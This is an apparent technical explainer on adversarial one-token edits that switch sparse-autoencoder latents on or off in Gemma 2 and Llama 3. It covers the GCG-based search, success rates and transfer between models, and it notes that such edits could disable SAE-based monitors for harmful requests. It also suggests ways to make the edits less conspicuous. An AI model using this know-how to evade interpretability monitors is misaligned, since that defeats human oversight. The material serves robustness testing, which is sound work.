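*HotFlip* (2017) used this idea to choose single-character changes that fooled a text classifier. The estimate takes one backward pass, whereas exact values would take a forward pass for every possible swap (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). Since $g^\top e_v$ is the same for all candidates, the search only has to rank the vocabulary by $g^\top e_{\tilde v}$.

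The concept overlap ratio is a count divided by $k$, so a very small change in an embedding nearly always leaves it unchanged. Its gradient is therefore zero, and it can't serve as the loss. Li and colleagues instead take gradients of the cosine similarity between two vectors of encoder scores, which changes smoothly. They lower the similarity to the original text in an untargeted search and raise the similarity to the second text in a targeted search.

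But cosine similarity covers all latents, including the many thousands that are inactive on both texts, and it can rank two edits in the wrong order. In the toy SAE, the original hidden state is $(2, 1)$. Compare the earlier edit with another that moves the state much further:

| Edited hidden state | Encoder scores of latents 1 to 5 | Cosine similarity to the original scores | Overlap, k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
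| (1.7, 1.1) | 1.7, 0.9, 0.95, −0.05, −1.1 | 0.991 | 50% |
| (4, 1) | 3.0, 1.5, −0.3, 1.1, −1.2 | 0.884 | 100% |

The first edit hardly changes the cosine similarity of the scores but replaces half of the set of top latents, whereas the second changes the similarity far more and keeps the same two latents on top. Li and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is smooth, to find candidate tokens, then use the overlap ratio to choose among them.

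### Running the search

The procedure adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding prompts that make language models produce harmful answers. For a chosen position in the text it works like this:

1. Run the current text and the closing phrase through the model, and compute the encoder scores at the last position.
2. Take the gradient of the cosine loss at the chosen position and keep the 300 tokens that should reduce the loss most.
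3. Draw 200 candidates at random from these 300, put each one into the text, and run the model and the encoder again.
4. Compute the concept overlap ratio for each candidate. If the best candidate improves on the current text, adopt it. Otherwise keep the current text.
5. Repeat, for 10 rounds in an untargeted search or 30 in a targeted one.

The search runs for several rounds because the gradient is a poor guide to distant tokens. After each replacement, the search recomputes the gradient and gets a new list of 300 candidate tokens. Every round replaces the same token, so the final text still differs from the original by only one token.

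Li and colleagues run a separate search for each position in a text of $n$ tokens, plus one in which they add a token at the end. The added token starts as one from the model's continuation of the text. They report the average over all $n + 1$ searches.

For untargeted replacement, the pseudocode starts the search from the original text, whose cosine similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value. The gradient there is zero, so any ranking of tokens in the first round reflects rounding errors. The problem goes away once a different token is substituted, so it probably wastes no more than one or two of the ten rounds. A tester can avoid it by starting from a random token.

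A search can also get stuck. Each round makes 200 draws from the list of 300 tokens and can draw the same token more than once, so it tries about half of the list on average. If none of those tokens improves the overlap, the text stays the same, and so do the gradient and the list. After five such rounds, the search has tried about 96% of the list, so more rounds can hardly help. Restarting from a different token or keeping more than 300 candidates would be a better use of the time.

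### How long it takes

All the experiments ran on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The first version reports that its most compute-intensive setting, a targeted search with 50 rounds of 600 candidates on one of the longer texts, took about 10 minutes, or roughly 50 candidates per second.

At that rate, the 6,000 candidates of a 30-round targeted search take two minutes per position. A sentence of 25 tokens has 26 positions to search, counting the added token, so 200 such sentences would take the GPU about a week. Stopping the computation at the layer that the SAE reads (layer 30 of 42 in the main Gemma 2 9B experiments) would shorten the search, as would reusing the model's work on the tokens before a position for all candidates at that position.

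Trying Gemma 2's whole vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens at one position would take about 85 minutes. The gradient search tries at most 6,000 candidates, a little over 2% of the vocabulary. An exhaustive search is too slow for a full evaluation but practical for a few short texts, and it would show how close the gradient search comes to the best token.

### What one token changed

In the main results, for the 131,000-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, untargeted edits reduced the overlap with the original text from 100% to roughly 20–30%. Targeted edits nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Li and colleagues report similar trends for the other SAEs and datasets.

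The unrelated pairs also had an overlap of about 20–30% before any editing. So a text with one changed token shares about as few top latents with its original as a business headline shares with a sports headline.

In one untargeted example, the search replaced "Depot" in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" with "UITableView", the name of a component that programmers use to display lists in iPhone apps. The overlap fell to 23.8%, so about three quarters of the top latents were new. Some of that change is reasonable, because the headline no longer names the retailer and a latent for office supplies or shops should turn off. But the rest of the headline still reports disappointing profits, and losing one name doesn't seem enough to justify replacing most of the set.

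In one targeted example, the search edited "Federated sales decline in August", a headline about a department-store company, to make its active latents overlap more with those of "Legendary double for El Guerrouj", a headline about a Moroccan runner. Replacing "sales" with "defenses" raised the overlap from 27.1% to 61.3%.

If $k$ were 100, the business headline would have shared 27 latents with the running headline before the edit and 61 after it, so at least 34 latents must have entered the top 100 and 34 others must have left. The edited headline can overlap with its original by at most about 66%, which counts the 27 latents that the original shared with the running headline and the 39 latents in the edited headline that the running headline lacks.

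This example is weaker evidence against the SAE than it first appears. "Defenses" is common in American sports reporting, and without "sales" little in the headline marks it as business news, so an SAE that moved towards sports may have been responding to the new word's meaning. Other successful replacements have no such link to the second text. In a comment on a horror film, the Portuguese word "atividade" ("activity") raised the overlap with an unrelated film comment from 29.2% to 67.3%.

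Untargeted edits had a larger effect overall than targeted ones. Li and colleagues say this is because suppressing dominant latents is easier than activating a specific new set. An untargeted search can succeed by moving the hidden state almost anywhere else, while a targeted search has to move it close to one particular state.

### Replacing a word or adding one at the end

The first version of the study reports replacements and added tokens separately, which shows how much the position matters. These are its results for news headlines, with a single token changed or added:

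| Model | Edit | Overlap left with the original, untargeted | Relative rise in overlap with the second text, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | replacement, average over positions | 22.2% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | added at the end | 17.6% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | replacement, average over positions | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | added at the end | 14.5% | 56.2% |

The rises in the last column are relative to the starting overlap. If the overlap starts at 33%, a 25% rise brings it to about 41%, and a 56% rise brings it to about 51%.

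For targeted edits, adding a token at the end worked more than twice as well as replacing one. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because recent tokens have more influence on the hidden state. The added token comes right before the closing phrase. In the first version, targeted searches also tried more candidates for an added token (50 rounds of 600) than for a replacement (30 rounds of 200), so the larger search may explain part of the gap.

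These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-doubling in the final version, which is an average over mostly replacement positions. The final version kept the same number of rounds and candidates for targeted replacement. Its limit on the starting overlap makes large relative rises easier, since a rise to 50% doubles an overlap of 25% but increases one of 33% by only about half. This can explain only part of the difference. For a tester trying to reproduce the result, a relative rise anywhere between a quarter and a doubling would be consistent with what Li and colleagues have published for one-token targeted edits.

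### Earlier and later layers

Layer depth affects the two kinds of edit in opposite ways. The first version tested this on the Art & Science sentences by adding tokens at the end, three for targeted edits and one for untargeted edits. All figures are overlaps in per cent:

| Model and layer | With the second text, before | With the second text, after a targeted edit | With the original, after an untargeted edit |
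| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 10 | 41.7 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 21.4 | 51.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | 47.2 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 36.1 | 57.9 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 15.7 | 39.1 | 6.3 |

In deeper layers, targeted edits end with less overlap with the second text's latents, while untargeted edits leave less of the original set. The same two trends appear in the final version, which tested one-token edits on AdvBench. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers hold more abstract and distributed representations, which would make it harder for one token to activate a specific set of latents but easier to disrupt the existing set.

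A simpler explanation for much of the table is that unrelated texts already share fewer latents in deeper layers. The first column of figures shows this decline, and the other two columns fall with it. The gain from a targeted edit doesn't shrink with depth. In Llama 3 8B it grows from 16 points at layer 10 to 30 points at layer 30, and in Gemma 2 9B it stays between 18 and 23 points.

The untargeted results in Gemma 2 9B also follow the starting overlap closely. At every layer, the edited sentence shares 40% to 48% as many latents with the original as the unrelated sentence does. In Llama 3 8B, this proportion falls from 44% at layer 10 to 32% at layer 30, so the deeper SAEs in that model seem somewhat easier to disrupt. Comparing layers by raw overlap alone would miss this, so testers should also report the overlap between unrelated texts at each layer.

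In the last column, a sentence with one added token shares fewer top latents with its original than an unrelated sentence does. This is possible because the unrelated sentence is still ordinary English prose, while the added token can be a name from computer code, such as "setImageBitmap", which may push the hidden state away from anything that prose produces.

### Trying the same edit on another model

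An attacker may not have access to the monitored model. The first version therefore applied edits found on Llama 3 8B to Gemma 2 9B, and vice versa. The two models' latents don't correspond, so the test compares overlaps within each model.

Untargeted edits lost about half of their effect in the other model, where they reduced the overlap with the original by 41–45%, compared with 80–89% in the model they came from. Targeted edits at the end of the text kept about two thirds of their effect, with a relative rise of 46–49% instead of 69–75%. For targeted replacements, the relative rise fell from 29–32% to 16–19%.

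Comparing the untargeted figures with results from random tokens in the same positions would show how much of the effect comes from the search. Even swapping a word for a synonym reduces the overlap by around 30%, so the 41–45% reduction in the second model may mostly be due to the presence of an odd token.

Targeted transfer is harder to explain that way, because we wouldn't expect a random token to move a text towards one particular other text. The meaning of the added tokens might explain it. In one example, the original sentence is about Islamic architecture, the second text is about self-driving vehicles, and the search added "UAV AMC algorithms" (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle). Two models trained on similar text would both associate those words with autonomous vehicles, and any SAE that tracks topics should respond to them. If most transfer works like this, it is only weak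 evidence that SAEs in different models share a flaw.

Gemma and Llama use different tokenizers, so a word that is one token for Gemma may be several for Llama. A one-token edit for Gemma can therefore be a longer edit for Llama.

### Best positions and conspicuous words

Averaging the overlap over positions works as a general measure of an SAE's stability, but it understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker would choose the position with the lowest overlap. Suppose a text has ten positions, and the most disruptive edit at each one leaves an overlap of 80% at nine of them and 10% at the tenth. The average is 73%, which looks fairly stable, although one edit removes nearly all the overlap. Reporting the lowest overlap next to the average takes no extra computation, since the search has already computed both.

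The figures also depend on how thorough the search was. Li and colleagues expect that more GPU memory or more rounds would produce stronger attacks. As with the embedding search, failing to find a low overlap doesn't prove that none exists.

Most of the replacements, however, are easy for a person to notice. Besides "UITableView" and "atividade", the published examples include "IBarButtonItem" in a sentence about sculpture and "MyBatis", a software library, at the end of a request. A filter that flags words to which the model assigns very low probability in context would also catch them. Some edits may also produce different tokens when converted to text and tokenized again. One search turned "once again" into "onceadaptiveStyles", which the tokenizer may split into different tokens from the ones the search used. A tester should convert each winning edit to text, tokenize it again and confirm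 that the overlap is still low.

A tester can find less conspicuous edits by restricting the 300 candidates to tokens to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability at that position. The overlap would presumably fall less, but the result would be more informative about the texts an SAE processes in normal use.

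## Switching one chosen latent on or off

A distress monitor may depend on a single latent, so a tester also needs to know how easily one token can flip a latent chosen in advance. The search still works through the text one position at a time, but it needs a different loss and way to pick the best candidate.

### A loss for one latent

Write $a_j$ for the encoder score of latent $j$, and let $t$ be the target. Li and colleagues use the logarithm of the target's share of the total, after exponentiating every score:

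$$\ell_t = \ln\frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The search raises $\ell_t$ to switch the latent on and lowers it to switch the latent off. The published formula uses the code $z$ instead of the scores, but a tester should use the scores, because an inactive latent has $z = 0$ whatever its score, and a gradient through $z$ therefore gives no information about how to raise that score.

The gradient of $\ell_t$ with respect to the hidden state is $w_t - \sum_j p_j w_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of latent $j$. The search therefore moves the target's score relative to an average that gives the highest-scoring latents the most weight. This only approximates the condition for switching a latent, which depends on the target's score alone under JumpReLU and on its score relative to those near the $k$th place under TopK.

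In the toy SAE with $k = 2$, the small edit from the earlier example moves latent 2 from second to third in rank, which switches it off. Its share still rises slightly, from 20.6% to 20.8%, because the total has fallen. Li and colleagues use the target latent's share to propose tokens and its rank among all latents to choose between them. They count a success only if the latent turns on or off.

Rank is a good measure for TopK latents, but it can mislead for JumpReLU latents. Before the edit, latent 2 of the toy SAE ranks second and is off, while latent 3 ranks third and is on, because their cutoffs differ. The margin is a better measure for a JumpReLU latent because it reaches zero exactly where the latent flips. It also changes smoothly, so it can serve as the loss.

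Each search runs for 10 rounds of 100 candidates. At the earlier rate of about 50 candidates per second, that takes 20 seconds per position, or about 43 minutes for five latents in a 25-token sentence. Running a candidate produces scores for all latents, so a tester can save them and check whether a search aimed at one latent also flipped another.

### Which latents the search tries

Li and colleagues try five latents per text and choose them differently in each condition. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, the first version of the study, tried ten and gives separate success rates. These are its results for replacing one token, in per cent:

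| Goal | Latents tried | Llama 3 8B, Art & Science | Llama 3 8B, AG News | Gemma 2 9B, Art & Science | Gemma 2 9B, AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted, switch on | lowest values on the text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Untargeted, switch off | highest values on the text | 34.3 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Targeted, switch on | off on the text, on for the second text | 59.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
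| Targeted, switch off | on for the text, off on the second text | 86.4 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 92.2 |

Adding a token at the end gave similar rates: 23–31% for untargeted switching off, 56–63% for targeted switching on and 82–95% for targeted switching off.

The final version reports that one token can manipulate over 60% of the selected latents, and about 90% when the aim is to switch them off. Both figures are close to those in the targeted rows of the table, so they probably don't describe the untargeted conditions. The claim that "90% of latents can be switched off" needs the qualification that these latents were already known to be off on another text from the same dataset.

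Li and colleagues point out this selection effect. In the targeted conditions, the second text guarantees that some input puts the latent in the desired state. The rate near 60% for switching latents on is still a real finding, because the second text doesn't guarantee that a single token is enough. But the rate applies only to latents that are active on the texts in the dataset, and a latent active on 1% of those texts is about 100 times as likely to be tested as one active on 0.01%. A rarely active latent, such as one for distress, might behave quite differently.

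The untargeted switch-off condition has the opposite problem, because some of its latents may be active on nearly every input. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Gemma Scope*, the collection that includes the Gemma SAEs tested here, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs of several widths had a cluster of latents that were active extremely often.

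The closing phrase, "The previous sentence is about", may matter even more, because a latent that responds to it will be active on both texts of a pair. The targeted condition excludes such latents, but the untargeted condition may select them, and editing the sentence before the phrase is unlikely to turn them off. If these shared latents never switched off and the others did so 88% of the time, about 65% of the selected latents would have to be shared to give an overall rate of 31%. That is twice the overlap between unrelated texts, but the most active latents may well overlap more than the rest, and nobody has published the figure.

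These success rates, like the overlap figures, are averages over positions, so they understate what an attacker can do. The share of latents that flip at one or more positions is at least the published average, and probably much higher.

### Two headlines and their ranks

The published examples give the target's rank before and after the edit, and its rank on the second text where there is one:

| Text | Replacement | Rank before | Rank after | Rank on the second text |
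| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" | "bounce" → "estate" | 9,715 | 9 | 3 |
| Film comment praising Alan Arkin | "than" → "computer" | 8,351 | 15 | 7 |
| "Colgate to cut workforce" | "to" → "mycelium" | 4 | 1,247 | 83,590 |
| "Update 1: Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent" | "Percent" → "Explanation" | 8 | 3,006 | – |

Whether a latent at a given rank is on depends on how many latents are active at once. Lieberum and colleagues report about 50 active latents per token on average in one set of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The number varies between SAEs and between tokens, but a latent ranked 9th is very probably on and one ranked 1,247th is almost certainly off.

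For the Google headline, the second text is "Owners Seek Best Ballpark Deal for Expos", about a baseball team looking for a stadium. The target latent ranks third in that text, and the single word "estate" lifts it past 9,706 others in the Google headline, which is about a stock market debut. That would be a serious error if the latent stood for baseball. If it stands for property or land, "estate" is a good reason for it to turn on. Li and colleagues identify the latent only by its number, 2109, so the example shows that one word can switch the latent on, but not that it was wrong for the latent to turn on.

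In the Colgate headline, the edit removes the word that makes the job cuts a future plan. "Colgate to cut workforce" becomes "Colgate mycelium cut workforce", which reads like garbled news of cuts that have already happened. This could reasonably turn off a latent for corporate plans, but a latent for layoffs should stay on. The edit takes the target latent out of the active set, but the latent's score remains fairly high, so the hidden state still looks related to it. It ranks 1,247th in an SAE with 131,000 latents, which is in the top 1% and far above its rank on the second text, a headline about a coach.

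In the examples of untargeted switching off, the targets start at ranks 3, 8, 10 and 16, although the stated rule picks the five most active latents. The selection may have been looser than described, or some higher-scoring latents may have been below their own cutoffs and so not counted as active. Publishing each latent's score and cutoff would show which explanation is right.

### Why the least active latents stayed off

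The search never switched on the latents with the lowest activation. Li and colleagues think this is most likely because many of them are dead, meaning no input can activate them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which they cite, found that up to 90% of latents were dead in SAEs trained without countermeasures, but only 7% were dead in its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained with countermeasures. If only 7% of latents are dead, they could explain a success rate of zero only if the selection rule picked them nearly every time.

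The choice of targets might explain the zero success rate, depending on what "lowest activation" means. Every inactive latent has an activation of zero, so activation alone can't single out five of them. If the selection used encoder scores instead, it took the five lowest out of as many as 131,000. Those latents are generally far below their cutoffs, and one token would probably fail to switch them on even if none were dead. A dead latent with a very negative bias could also rank lowest on many texts, in which case the result would rest on only a handful of different latents. But if the selection broke ties between inactive latents arbitrarily, most of the targets may have been ordinary latents. The result would then be more interesting, because it would suggest that one token can rarely switch on a latent picked at random.

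Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how much text someone has checked. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if it does not activate in 10 million tokens. A latent that activates once per 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of being counted as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that some latents it had counted as dead still activate occasionally.

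A latent can also be alive but never active at the end of the closing phrase, where the test measures it. This may be true of latents that respond only to particular tokens, such as emojis.

Live latents are probably not hard to switch on in general when the search can change more of the text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested searches on 205 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. Its methods build on the same token search and add a penalty for unnatural text. For about 95% of the latents, they produced text that activated the latent more strongly than the strongest example from a training corpus. However, Graham and colleagues picked the latents by hand for being interesting and varied. Because the searches could change many tokens, the result also doesn't show how many live latents a single token can switch on.

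A better test of the dead-latent explanation would draw latents at random from those that are off on the given text but known to be active at the last position on other texts. If the search switches on latents near the cutoff but not those far below it, distance from the cutoff is the more likely explanation for the zero.

### Why switching off is easier

In each condition in the table of success rates, switching a latent off succeeds more often than switching one on. Sparsity alone is a reason to expect this, because with 50 of 131,000 latents active, the average latent is off on 99.96% of tokens. As with whole sets of latents, a large move in almost any direction is therefore likely to turn an active latent off, but only a move into a small region turns an inactive one on.

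This argument applies to large changes in the hidden state. Small ones may leave the target latent on the same side of its cutoff, and indeed synonym replacements flipped none of the selected latents. The words that do flip a latent are mostly out of place, like "mycelium", and may change the hidden state more than a synonym would.

The advantage doesn't hold in every condition. Targeted searches switched latents on about twice as often as untargeted searches switched them off. The choice of latents can affect how often a search succeeds more than whether it tries to switch them on or off.

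### Two clearly labelled latents

Neuronpedia, a public website, shows SAE latents with their labels and the texts that activate them most. Li and colleagues used it to choose latents with clear meanings in Gemma 2 9B, then tried to switch each one off in the sentence that activates it most. Each latent therefore starts near its highest recorded activation and should be hard to switch off.

The test dropped the closing phrase and read the SAE at tokens where Neuronpedia records high activation. The two published cases involve a latent for words like "hurled", "fled" and "fell", and one for "was", "has" and "is":

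| Latent | Token where the SAE reads | Replacement earlier in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "hurled", "fled", "fell" (layer 29) | "radio" | "was" → "intelligence" |
| | "hurled" | "several" → "Mesozoic" |
| | "post" | "against" → "After" |
| "was", "has", "is" (layer 35) | "lipids" | "cir" in "cirrhogenic" → "Swedish" |
| | "blood" | "on" → "Elaboración" |
| | "was" | "the" → "rawDesc" |

The failures at "hurled" and "was" are the most troubling. They are harder to excuse than the Google example because the word each label refers to is still in the sentence. An edit ten words before "hurled" turns off the latent for such verbs at "hurled", and an edit five words before "was" turns off the second latent at "was".

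The labels were imprecise even before the edits. The latent for "hurled" was also strongly active at "radio" and "post", which suggests that it responds to something broader than the verb, such as a violent scene.

Each token in the table needed its own edit. Li and colleagues don't show a single edit that switches a latent off at all three tokens, so a monitor that uses the latent's highest activation anywhere in the text might still detect it.

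They call the attacks very successful in this setting and suggest that interpretable latents may be especially vulnerable, but they give no success rate, and two chosen latents aren't enough to estimate one. The first version also reports that replacing a token worked better here than adding one at the end, which is unsurprising because the added token comes after the positions where the latents are read.

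### Choosing latents and recording the trials

A tester who wants a rate that other people can interpret could proceed like this:

1. Run the SAE on a large sample of texts, reading it at the same position as in the test, and count how often each latent is active. Exclude those that never are, and report how many there were and how many texts the check covered.
2. Draw the targets at random from the remaining latents, separately for switching on and switching off. Report the number of different latents as well as the number of trials, since one latent may come up on many texts.
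3. For every trial, save the latent's starting score and cutoff, the position edited, the position read and the final score. Under TopK, the $k$th highest score takes the place of the cutoff.
4. Report the average success rate over positions and the share of latents that flip at one or more positions, both broken down by starting margin.

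## Checking that the model's predictions stayed the same

A flip counts against a latent's label only if the model still treats the text much as it did before. A tester can check this in four ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: reading what the model writes, training a probe on its hidden states, comparing its most likely next tokens, or calculating the KL divergence at every position the edit could affect. Li and colleagues used summaries and probes but did not compare next-token probabilities, so their results don't show how many of the flips would pass a stricter check.

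### Comparing generated summaries

Because each input ends with "The previous sentence is about", the model's continuation is a short summary of the text. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, the first version of the study, Li and colleagues generated summaries before and after 100 successful edits of each kind. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the two summaries had the same main topic, and took the majority verdict over five generations. These are the shares of edits that passed, in per cent:

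| Model and texts | One token replaced | One token added | Three tokens added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, Art & Science | 100 | 98 | 93 |
| Llama 3 8B, AG News | 96 | 95 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, Art & Science | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AG News | 95 | 94 | – |

Two summaries can share a main topic and still differ substantially. One of the test sentences describes a woman who paints surreal dreamscapes, and Llama's summary of it discusses the painting. After the search added "RadiationLTE regulatory", the summary became a biography of the artist that included a year of birth. GPT-4.1-mini passed this pair, although the change in the summary could explain why a latent for biographies would turn on.

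In one pair that failed this check, the search added "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma's summary then described the geometry of curves and surfaces. The edit had changed how the model interpreted the text, so any latents that switched to geometry as a result were working properly.

Li and colleagues also labelled 100 pairs of summaries by hand and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 98 of them. But the pass rates in the table average between 96% and 97%, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have matched their labels almost as often. A sample with equal numbers of changed and unchanged topics would test the judge better.

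The experiment also lacks a comparison with unedited text. The model sampled its words partly at random (at a temperature of 0.7), so even two summaries of the same text can differ. If the judge passes 99% of such pairs, a 94% pass rate with edits means that about 5% of the edits changed the topic. If it passes only 94% of them, the edits may not have changed the topic at all.

For the final version, Li and colleagues read summaries by hand instead. They report that the summaries sometimes differ, perhaps by chance, and rarely reflect the inserted token. They give examples but no counts, so readers can't tell how often the summaries differ. If the model always chose the most likely token, any difference would come from the edit rather than chance.

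### Probing for one broad concept

The main check in the final version is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues trained one for each model and dataset. Depending on the dataset, the probe detects whether a request is harmful, a headline is about business, a film comment is positive, or a sentence is about art or the humanities. Every probe classified at least 90% of the original texts correctly.

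They then ran each probe on 600 edited texts. The table gives the rise in missed detections, in percentage points:

| Model | Harmful request | Business headline | Positive comment | Art or humanities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The largest rise is 4.5 points, or 27 more misses among 600 texts. Li and colleagues say the differences are not significant but report no test. They also don't give the miss rates on the original texts, which could have been anywhere up to 10%. A 4.5-point rise would more than triple a miss rate of 2% but increase a rate of 10% by less than half. Sentiment has the largest rise in all three models, perhaps because the sentiment of a short film comment often depends largely on a single word.

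Li and colleagues use the probes to address the objection that the edits might disrupt the language model rather than the SAE. They argue that the broad concept survives in the hidden states, and the table supports that. But they also conclude that the edits don't substantially alter the model's internal representations, which a probe can't show.

The toy SAE shows why. Suppose a probe's score depends only on the second coordinate of the hidden state, and an edit moves the state from $(2, 1)$ to $(-2, 1)$. The probe's score stays the same. Latents 1 and 2, which were active with $k = 2$, turn off because their encoder scores drop from 1.8 and 0.9 to $-0.6$ and $-0.3$. Latent 3 turns on because its score rises from 0.7 to 2.7. In a real model too, a probe's score depends on a single direction, so the hidden state can move any distance at right angles to that direction without changing the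 score.

The probe results also don't separate edits that replaced most of the top latents from edits aimed at a single latent. Li and colleagues drew the 600 texts to balance SAE widths and attack settings. Edits that replaced most of the top latents probably move the hidden state further, so their miss rate may be higher than the average.

A model's answer may change even if a readout from its hidden state stays exactly the same. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.2 3B, which had to count repeated tokens under five phrasings of the instruction. For two of the phrasings, converting the hidden state before layer 26 directly into token probabilities gave 10, the correct count, as the most probable number. The model answered 14 under one of these phrasings and 10 under the other. This example covers only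 one task on a small model.

Measuring how far the whole hidden state moved would catch changes in directions that a probe doesn't measure, but it wouldn't show whether those changes matter. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewrites that kept the meaning strongly shifted the geometry of late layers, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning did.

If a one-token edit switches off the latents that an SAE-based monitor relies on, a simple probe for harmful requests will usually still detect the request. That doesn't prove that probes are more robust in general, because the search for edits targeted the latents. A search that targeted the probe might succeed just as often.

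### From "outputs" to "activations"

Li and colleagues changed their claim about what stayed the same between the two versions of their study. In the May 2025 abstract, they wrote that the edits work "without notably affecting the outputs of the base LLMs themselves". In the later abstract, they wrote that the edits do not notably affect the model's activations. The new claim fits the change in their evidence, which came from judged summaries in the first version and comes mainly from probes in the final one.

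The newer wording leaves out a claim about outputs that the final version no longer tests systematically. But taken literally, it can't be right, because an SAE calculates its latents from the hidden state alone, so an unchanged hidden state would give unchanged latents. If only a quarter of the top latents remain after an edit, the hidden state has changed, and the probes show only that one broad concept can still be read from it.

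The published evidence that "predictions barely change" consists of topic judgements on short summaries. Of the one-token edits tested, 94% to 100% kept the same main topic. Neither version reports a KL divergence or how often the most likely token stayed the same. The flips may well pass such a check, but so far the claim is inferred from these much coarser topic judgements.

Filling this gap would take little computing time. In the main experiments, the SAE reads the last position of the input, where the model also predicts the first word of its summary. Running the full model once on the original text and once on each winning edit would give the probability distributions for that word before and after the edit.

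### Comparing next-token probabilities

The simplest way to compare predictions is to check whether the most likely next token is the same for both texts. This check needs no threshold and is easy to explain, but it can flag a tiny change and miss a large one. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a shift from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51% changes the top token, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. A shift from 99% and 1% to 51% and 49% keeps the same top token, although the divergence is 0.62 nats, nearly 800 times as large.

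KL divergence takes every token's probability into account, so it catches the second shift. The difficulty lies in deciding how much divergence is small enough to ignore. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the limit $\tau$ a concrete meaning. If the divergence is at most $\tau$ nats, the probability of any token or group of tokens can have changed by at most

$$\sqrt{\tau/2}$$

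| KL limit in nats | Largest possible change in any probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 7.1 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 22.4 percentage points |

The limit restricts changes in percentage points, so it still allows a rare token's probability to change by a large factor. For example, if a token that begins a harmful answer rises from 0.1% to 1% while the others shrink in proportion, the divergence is about 0.007 nats. That is within a limit of 0.01 nats, even though the token has become ten times as likely. If a test concerns particular tokens, such as the first word of a refusal, the tester should report their probabilities separately.

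KL divergence can also be too strict. It rises if the model moves probability from "painter" to "artist", which hardly matters to someone checking a latent for finance. Many edits should also change the prediction somewhat, such as the one that removed the retailer's name from the Office Depot headline. A KL limit excludes these edits, and some whose effect on the prediction is irrelevant to the latent. The flips that remain are better evidence against the label, but the limit may have excluded others that also count against it.

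### Which positions to score

For an edit in the middle of a text, the tester also has to decide which predictions to compare. Predictions before the edited position can't change, so including them lowers the average divergence. Suppose a text has 25 tokens, the edit is at position 20, and the divergence averages 0.3 nats over the last six positions. The average over the whole text is then only 0.072 nats.

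A large divergence at the edited position is unsurprising, because the model is predicting what follows a different word there. A tester can report this position separately and apply the limit only to later positions, provided they state this in the report. When the edit adds a token, every later token moves one place to the right, so the tester has to compare the predictions at each original token with those at its shifted copy.

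To cover a whole answer, the tester can let the model continue the original text, then place that same continuation $y$ after both texts and add up the divergences at each step. Averaged over many sampled continuations, the sum equals the divergence between the two distributions over complete answers:

$$KL\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P(y \mid x')\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t} KL_t$$

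Here $KL_t$ is the divergence between the two predictions for token $t$, given the same earlier tokens of the answer. If the model instead wrote a separate answer for each text, one early difference in wording would make all later positions incomparable.

The sum grows with the length of the answer, so a limit that suits one token is very strict for fifty. A report should give the number of positions along with the total and the largest single value. An average of 0.01 nats over 50 positions could mean a slight shift everywhere or a shift of 0.5 nats at one position, which might be the one that decides the answer.

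Some SAE research uses "output KL" to measure how much information a sparse code preserves on an unchanged text. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), for example, compares the model's original predictions with those it makes when a hidden state is encoded into a sparse code and decoded again, averaged over layers. A low value of this kind doesn't show that editing the text left the predictions unchanged.

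### How predictions respond when the hidden state moves

Experiments that change hidden states directly suggest that a tester can't replace the KL calculation by showing that the hidden state moved only a short distance, because equally long changes can have very different effects.

In 2024, Gurnee found that replacing a hidden state in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as a random change of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim later narrowed this gap by using more realistic random directions.

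They also found a flaw in an earlier comparison that matters for text edits. Moving from the original state $h$ towards another state $x$ means adding $x - h$, which partly erases $h$. This changed the predictions more than moving along $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between two unrelated states. Replacing a word likewise erases the old word and adds a new one, so a fair control is a different replacement at the same position, rather than random noise or an added token.

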